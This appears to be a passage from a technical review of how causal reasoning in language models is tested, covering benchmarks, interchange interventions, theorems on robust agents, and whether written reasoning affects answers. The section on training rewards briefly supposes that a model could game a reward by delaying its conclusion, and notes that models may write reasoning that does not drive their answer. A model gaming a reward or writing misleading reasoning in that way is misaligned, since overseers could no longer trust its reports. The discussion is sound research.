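|---|---|---|
| CLadder | Yes/no questions with a graph and probabilities | GPT-5.5 94.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5% |
| CounterBench | Yes/no questions about invented events | GPT-5.6 Sol 52.1%, GPT-5.5 50.3% |
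| WhatIfBench | Written answers to what-if questions | GPT-5.5 64.6 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 59.1 |
| CausalDS | Data analysis (only items marked right or wrong) | GPT-6 Astra 96.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%, GPT-5.5 81.0% |
| ACED, repair | Choosing experiments and fixing a system | GPT-6 Astra 43%, GPT-6.1 Sol 32%, Claude Opus 5.5 17% |

The second part of ACED shows that performance depends heavily on whether a model is told which effect to investigate or has to choose one itself. When the task named the effect, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% of yes/no and probability questions correctly, but it passed fewer than 4% of the repair tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which did best on the repair tasks, answered only 62% of those questions correctly. Its score on harder questions ranged from 41% to 77% depending on the program that managed its steps, so these scores reflect the set-up as well as the model.

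In the repair tasks, models that tried a working fix almost always recommended it. The models struggled to find one, especially when two independent causes each explained part of the loss. GPT-6 Astra fixed 6% of those systems and GPT-6.1 Sol fixed none.

### A protocol for a trained model

Most of these tests compare finished models from different companies. To find out what a model learns from a training signal, researchers need to train two copies that differ only in that signal. Both would read the same stories and tables and get the same amount of practice, with the same question format and similar arithmetic. One would learn to answer questions about interventions, such as how many patients would recover if doctors treated everyone. The other, the control, would learn to answer questions about what the table shows, such as how many treated patients recovered. If the first copy did better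 on new intervention questions, the advantage would have to come from the causal part of its training.

The test should separately vary the graph, the mechanisms that connect the variables, and the vocabulary. Each can be familiar or new, giving eight groups of questions. A model that does well until the words change has probably learned something about the words. If it fails only on "exclusive or" rules, it may have learned the graphs but not how to handle a new mechanism. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* separates abilities in a similar way.

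A second group should write part of the test with its own generator and keep that generator private. Clarke and colleagues recommend withholding the generator, or at least reporting how well a simple classifier does after training on the public data. People should also answer a sample of the questions, because a question that confuses careful readers is a poor test of a model. In *METER* (2026), which tests causal reasoning about a given context, people got 91.0% of the counterfactual questions right, while Qwen3-Next-Thinking, with examples in its prompt, got 72.5%.

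Each set of questions should include observation and intervention questions with different answers. The clinic's table can supply four items from the same numbers:

| What the story says about S | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| S is severity, which influences who gets treatment | Do treated patients recover more often than untreated ones? | No (58% against 70%) |
| S is severity, which influences who gets treatment | Would more patients recover if doctors treated everyone than if they treated nobody? | Yes (70% against 55%) |
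| S is a complication that arises later, and a coin flip decides treatment | Would more patients recover if doctors treated everyone than if they treated nobody? | No (58% against 70%) |
| Nothing about when S arises or how doctors choose | Would more patients recover if doctors treated everyone than if they treated nobody? | Cannot tell |

A model that only compares the raw rates gets the second item wrong, and one that always adjusts for S gets the third wrong. The fourth item leaves out information needed to answer it, so the correct answer is "cannot tell". Every item should offer that option, because offering it only on the fourth would give the answer away. If a set counts only when all four answers are right, a model that guesses among three options passes about one set in 81.

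In the interactive part, the model would choose its own experiments in a new system. If it fails, it may have chosen poor experiments or misread the results of good ones. To tell which, researchers can give it the results of another solver's experiments and ask for a conclusion, then give its own results to that solver. A model that draws the right conclusion from the other solver's results but not from its own needs practice in choosing experiments.

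### Forecasting the effects of its own advice

The shop whose chatbot recommends a television either confidently or with a warning could test whether a model can predict the effects of its own words, which none of these questions does. Before each conversation, the model would forecast how likely the customer is to buy after each version. A coin flip would then decide which version the customer gets. As with the private bank forecasts, customers would not see the model's forecasts, and the model would earn no reward for them.

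In the earlier example, 80% of customers bought the television after the confident version and 50% after the warning, so the warning lowered the purchase rate by 30 percentage points. With 500 customers per version, the margin of error is about 6 points. A model that reasoned correctly about the warning would forecast a drop of about 30 points.

An ordinary accuracy score could fail to reveal the difference. A model that forecasts 65% for both versions predicts no effect from the warning, but its expected squared error is 0.2275, not much worse than the 0.205 for perfect forecasts. Researchers should therefore compare the forecast effect with the measured effect. They should also include kinds of advice missing from the training records, because otherwise the model could succeed by reproducing memorized results.

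### How many questions are enough

Suppose the control gets 60% of the new intervention questions right and the trained model 70%. To tell these apart, researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula for the number of independent questions per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353

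where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%, the middle part measures the random variation in the two scores, and 0.1 is the difference between them.

Results on questions about the same graph aren't independent, because a model that misreads the graph may get them all wrong. If each graph has m questions and the correlation between their results is ρ, the number of questions has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten questions per graph and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so each model has to answer about 990 questions from 99 graphs. If the results for a graph always agreed, extra questions about it would add no information, and the test would need 353 graphs.

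Giving both models the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. If the trained model gets 20% of them right that the control gets wrong, and the control gets 10% right that the trained model gets wrong, about 233 questions are enough to detect the difference. More questions can't make up for training only one copy of each model, because two copies of the same model can differ due to the random order of their training data. Researchers should therefore repeat the training several times and check that the difference persists.

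Published tests often fall short of this. The CausalDS scores in the table rest on about 34 items per run, so a score of 81% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Leban and colleagues ran their test three times, but on the same tasks each time. Clarke and colleagues give GPT-5.5's score on CLadder a margin of 0.4 points, as if all 9,866 questions were independent, although the question generator draws on only a few dozen stories.

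### Arithmetic slips or missing rules

People disagree about what a model lacks when it fails a causal benchmark. One view is that many failures are slips in long calculations, and that a student who writes down the adjustment formula correctly but then multiplies wrongly still understands confounding. Small error rates add up over many steps, as they can in CauSim's larger systems, so falling scores on such systems don't prove that a model lacks the causal rules.

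Other failures involve no arithmetic. CounterBench has no numbers, and when Chen and colleagues made models set out the graph first, 86% of the errors came in the inference that followed. Vashishtha and colleagues found that models with up to 72 billion parameters typically failed at abduction, and that greater size didn't solve the problem. Calculating an effect well also seems to be a separate skill from knowing whether the data are enough to estimate it. In CausalDS, where models can run code, GLM 5.3 had the lowest overall error in its numerical estimates but answered only 72.8% of the right-or-wrong items correctly, and those items include the decisions to abstain.

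Test designers can reduce the role of arithmetic, as Astorga and colleagues did by giving CauSim's variables only discrete values. For CaLM, Chen and colleagues sorted wrong answers into types, so that a wrong result from a correct procedure counts separately from mistaking correlation for causation. But a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, so a more direct check is to ask for the same calculation without the causal problem.

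At the clinic, that means asking both for the recovery rate if doctors treated everyone and for the value of 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90%. A model that gets the sum wrong has trouble with arithmetic, and a calculator would help. If a model answers 70% for the sum but 58% for the recovery rate, it can do the calculation but fails to apply it to the problem, so a calculator wouldn't help.

### What a pass would leave open

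A trained model that beats its control on every part of the protocol would have shown skill with causal rules in unfamiliar invented systems, but not knowledge of real drugs or prices. Correct answers to direct questions also would not show that the model notices confounding when nobody mentions it, such as in the middle of a long task. A better test of that would be to give the model the clinic's records, ask for a staffing plan, and check whether it plans as if treatment does harm.

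The protocol also excludes only the shortcuts its designers thought of. Replacing CLadder's nouns with nonsense words had almost no effect on the scores, and a later study of simple cues rated CLadder among the least vulnerable benchmarks. The patterns that the random forest used were discovered after these checks. Two models could also give identical answers on every item, one by tracing the change through the graph and the other by matching each problem to a similar one from training. Their answers might differ only on a problem that nobody has written yet, and telling the models apart before then requires examining the computation inside the network.

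## Testing whether a model uses causal structure internally

Examining the network may be unnecessary if only a system that has learned the causes can answer well across a wide enough range of situations. Two theorems support a version of this claim.

### What a robust agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision, such as a prediction, and earns a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Before the agent decides, someone intervenes on the world and tells the agent how. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected score and the best possible one. Suppose its regret is zero for every intervention that changes a variable without regard to the others, and for every random mixture of such interventions. Then, except in rare cases where the numbers cancel out, its decisions reveal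 the whole causal graph behind the score, including variables the agent never observes, and all the probabilities.

The server example shows how this works. A randomly chosen server crashes 14.4% of the time after a restart and 20% of the time if left alone. An agent earns a point for correctly predicting whether a server will crash. It learns that with probability q someone will pull the plug, which counts as a crash, and that otherwise a script will leave the server alone. The chance of a crash is then

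q + (1 − q) × 0.2

which reaches one half at q = 0.375. An agent with no regret switches its prediction from "no crash" to "crash" at exactly this point, so an observer who sees the switch can work out the 20%. If the script restarts the server instead, the switch comes at q = 0.416, which gives the 14.4%. Together, the two switches show that restarting prevents crashes. An agent that had merely learned the company's logs, in which 40% of restarts came before a crash, would switch at q = 0.167 and lose points.

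Suppose the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1. It may switch anywhere between a 45% and a 55% chance of a crash. The recovered probability could be anywhere from 11% to 27% for leaving the server alone, and from 5% to 22% for restarting it. These ranges overlap, so the observer can no longer tell whether restarting helps. Richens and Everitt prove that, when regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to regret, and that the observer may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose well under such interventions.

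The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the part of the world that determines its score, so it doesn't cover the newspaper's bank forecasts or most advice. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper titled "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation".

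### What an agent with long goals must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study actions that do change the world. Their world has finitely many states, the agent sees the state completely, and the rules never change. Every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives goals with up to n steps to complete in order, and for each goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine the probability P of each next state after each action, with an error of at most

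√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

To recover P, the proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, one goal might require an action to produce a certain result more than k times in 100 attempts, and the other k times or fewer, with a different opening move for each. The agent's opening move shows which goal it treats as more likely to be met, and the value of k at which its choice changes gives an estimate of P.

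If P is 0.2 and the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.08 for goals of 101 steps and 0.04 for goals of 401 steps. So even an agent that often fails must know a lot about its world if it can manage very long goals. Rare events are an exception, because for P = 0.001 and 101 steps the bound is 0.006, six times the probability. The agent may therefore know almost nothing about a rare disaster.

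Nothing can be recovered from an agent that only pursues goals it can reach with its next action, because it needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely that action is to work.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

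This theorem recovers less causal knowledge than the earlier one. It gives the effects of the agent's actions, but not which variable causes which when several change together. If an action is followed by higher memory use and a higher temperature, it is almost never possible to tell from the probabilities whether one causes the other. An agent that can handle separate interventions on memory and temperature would have to know this. An agent therefore needs more causal knowledge to cope with a changed world than to pursue new goals in the same world.

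### How far a language model meets the assumptions

A prompt can specify the intervention and how the language model's answer will be scored, and an answer that nobody acts on doesn't change the world. In those respects, the private bank questions and the exercises with computed answers fit the first theorem well.

The other assumptions are harder to meet. Agents seldom see the complete state of their world, as with the hidden server dashboard. They must also be competent under every intervention or goal that the proof uses, but even the best model failed most of the repair tasks in ACED. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) recognizes that general agents are not equally competent at everything, so it offers a separate guarantee for each transition from one state to another.

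Even a perfect record would not show how the network reaches its decisions. A table listing the best decision for every intervention would satisfy the first theorem, and an observer could extract a causal model from it, although the table never calculates an effect. Richens and colleagues likewise stress that their result shows that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

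The first theorem implies that no training method can guarantee good decisions under all interventions if the training data are compatible with several causal structures that call for different decisions. Richens and Everitt note that rewards from many environments create an incentive for an agent to learn a causal model, but don't guarantee that the data are sufficient to learn it.

### Reading a value and swapping it

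Researchers study a network's computation directly by examining its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity from these activations. Suppose a network adds three digits, and a probe can accurately read the sum of the first two. The network may still not use that sum. It might add the digits in another order, and the probe might be calculating the first sum itself from the two digits in the activations.

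An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses the value:

1. Run the base problem, 2 + 3 + 4. The first sum is 5 and the answer is 9.
2. Run a source problem, 6 + 1 + 5, and record the activations in the part of the network that seems to hold the first sum, which is now 7.
3. Run the base problem again, but overwrite that part with the recorded activations and let the network finish.

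If the part holds the first sum and the network uses it, the answer should be 7 + 4 = 11. An answer of 9 suggests that the part has no effect, and an answer of 12 suggests that it holds the whole source problem.

Researchers repeat this with many pairs of problems. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the two-step procedure would. With random digits, a part of the network that has no effect on the answer would still score 6.7%, because the first sums in the two problems are sometimes equal. The chance score is much higher in a task with only two possible answers.

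Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the model's activations. When they altered it, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike those in training. The network had only learned to predict the next move, so prediction alone can produce an internal model that the network uses.

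### Right answers from the wrong procedure

If every swap gives the matching answer, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler causal model in which interventions have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example of a network that answers perfectly but fails this test. It outputs "true" only if both its inputs, x and y, are true. The intended procedure stores x in one unit and y in another. In the network, each unit also receives a little of the other input:

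unit 1 = 0.45x + 0.05y

unit 2 = 0.05x + 0.5y

where true counts as 1 and false as 0. The output is "true" if the units add up to more than 1. All four possible inputs give the right answer, but 6 of the 32 possible swaps fail. For example, take a base input with x false and y true, and swap in unit 1 from an input with x true and y false. The procedure now has two true values and outputs "true", but the network's units add up to 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs "false".

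### Turning the test into a training signal

Geiger and colleagues also use such swaps to train networks. In interchange intervention training, a program calculates what the procedure would output after a swap, and training adjusts the network's weights so that its own output matches. One such update fixed all six failures in the example. If the training loss reaches zero, the procedure is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network.

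In a larger test, the network saw four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit determined which of the other three to report. The test used combinations of digits and positions that were missing from training. The table gives the test accuracy in percent:

| Training | Ordinary answers | Answers after swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Training for probes | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Extra examples with rearranged digits | 90.9 | 92.0 |
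| Interchange training | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| Interchange training and training for probes | 96.0 | 96.6 |

"Training for probes" adjusted the network so that simple classifiers could read each digit from the matching part of the activations. This alone did not improve the test score, which illustrates that a network can store a value without using it properly. Interchange training also depended on swaps between positions to succeed, such as moving the internal value of the top-right digit to the bottom left. Without those swaps, accuracy on ordinary answers was 0.1%. The researchers were therefore using them to supply extra knowledge, that a digit means the same thing wherever it appears.

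Their third test used BERT, an early language model, on a task about how two sentences relate logically. When they trained it on extra examples, its answers were perfect but its interchange accuracy was very low. With interchange training at the sixth layer or later, both scores were close to 100%. The low score shows that the first model did not store the intermediate value where the researchers had chosen to look, but it could have stored the value elsewhere.

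The method can only teach a procedure that the developer already knows. This isn't a problem for the adjustment formula, which is known, but the method can't teach a network the causes of a disease that nobody understands.

### When the mapping does the work

In a large network, a value may be spread over many units that also hold other information. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function to the activations, swap some of the resulting numbers, and convert everything back. They train this function, called the alignment map, so that as many swaps as possible succeed.

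Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any procedure that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. Their proof makes some further assumptions, mainly that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- some setting of each layer can produce each possible output;
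- the network has enough units and layers to fit the order of the procedure's steps.

In the three-digit example, if the activations still contain every digit, a complicated map can compute the "first sum" itself by adding the first two digits. After the swap, the map can produce activations that lead to the answer 11, so the test would succeed even if the network never calculated the first sum.

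The experiments also included networks that couldn't do the task. One prompt read, "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the right continuation was "Juana". The proposed procedure had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a complicated map, the procedure matched untrained Pythia language models, whose weights were still random, almost perfectly.

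One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In these experiments, interchange accuracy with linear maps followed the model's performance on the task much more closely as training progressed. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some of it is stored nonlinearly. Interchange accuracy with linear maps was also sometimes higher than the network's own score on the task.

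Another reply is to require the map to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in training and testing, the complicated map failed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the approach on related grounds. It accepts that a network may implement an algorithm under some elaborate translation, but argues that not every such claim explains much, and connects explanation with generalization. This makes the objection less serious for tests on unfamiliar inputs, though ordinary held-out data may not be unfamiliar enough. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, complicated maps did well on new sentences as long as the names were familiar.

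A sensible test would fix the type of map in advance, change the names and wording between training and testing, and repeat the search on an untrained network. A high score would be weak evidence that the model uses causal structure if the untrained network scored just as well. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability research must disclose the assumptions behind its causal claims.

### Whether written reasoning affects the answer

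Many language models write out their reasoning, which seems to offer an easier view of how they reach an answer. But a model may settle on an answer first and then write reasoning that doesn't affect it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting the reasoning short at each token and making the model answer immediately. If pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after k tokens of reasoning and p_T its probability after all T tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

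(1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A model that is 95% sure of its answer from the start and stays that way scores zero. If the probability is 10% at first and jumps to 95% halfway through, the score is half of what it would be if the jump came at the very end.

Their other measure, sufficiency, is whether a second model gives the same answer when it sees only the reasoning as when it also sees the question. The researchers first remove the answer from the reasoning.

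Qwen2.5-3B was trained with RLVR separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, such as rotating a matrix or finding where two lines meet. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures reliably rose only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

To check whether the model needed its reasoning, Yu and colleagues also trained it to answer directly. Direct answering was as accurate as reasoning on puzzles where both measures had ended up low, but reasoning was 18 percentage points more accurate where at least one was high. This is consistent with the finding that the 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer intervention questions without calculating.

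Two changes to the training helped. On eight puzzles with very low scores, the researchers first used SFT on reasoning written by o3-mini, without the final answers, and then applied RLVR:

| Worked examples | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Final accuracy was about 30% without the worked examples and reached 50% to 63% with more of them. The other change added one of the two measures to the reward. This made the reasoning more important and more complete without lowering accuracy, and it needed no worked examples. It did not reliably raise accuracy on puzzles the model could rarely solve.

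Causal importance is an imperfect target for training, because a model that finds the answer early and then checks it scores lower than one that finds it at the end. A model could therefore earn a higher reward by delaying its conclusion. Delay probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since rewarding causal importance also generally raised sufficiency.

Cutting the text short also doesn't show which step matters. A more specific test would edit one step. If a model adding 2 + 3 + 4 has written "2 + 3 = 5", researchers could change the 5 to a 7 and check whether the answer becomes 11. A model that ignores the step would still answer 9, but so would one that notices the error and corrects it. Researchers would therefore have to read what the model writes next before concluding that it ignored the step.

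### Looking for causes before and after training

Recent projects have applied interchange interventions to language models. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) tests a proposed procedure by which a model tracks what characters in a story believe. *MIB* (2025) is a benchmark for interpretability methods, partly about locating causal variables. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) addresses networks that a single procedure only partly describes.

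In this research, a "causal variable" is a step in the network's own computation. A model could have a clear internal variable for a character's belief and still confuse correlation with causation when it reads the clinic's table. None of these papers compares a language model's internal variables before and after training on causal problems. Sutter and colleagues followed Pythia models through ordinary pretraining. Yu and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR, but they used general puzzles and examined only the written reasoning.

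The clinic could provide such a comparison. A model that reasons correctly should use doctors' treatment habits when asked how many treated patients recover, but not when asked how many would recover if doctors treated everyone. Researchers could give the model a second clinic as the source problem and swap in one internal value at a time. The right answers would be:

| Value taken from the second clinic | Recovery among treated patients | Recovery if doctors treated everyone |
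|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 70% |
| 20% of patients are severe, not 50% | 70% | 82% |
| Doctors treat half of each group | 70% | 70% |

The last row is the most informative. The same part of the network must change the answer about treated patients without changing the answer about treating everyone. A part that did nothing would meet only the second condition. If the model answered both questions from the raw recovery rate, both answers would change.

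Researchers would run the test on a model before causal training and on the two copies from the earlier protocol, one trained on intervention questions and one control. If only the intervention-trained copy passed, its training would have taught it to treat an intervention differently from an observation. If all three passed, the model had already learned the distinction in pretraining, and any gain in correct answers came from something else, such as better arithmetic. If the intervention-trained copy answered correctly but failed the swaps, it might be using another procedure or storing the values in a form that the chosen map doesn't capture.
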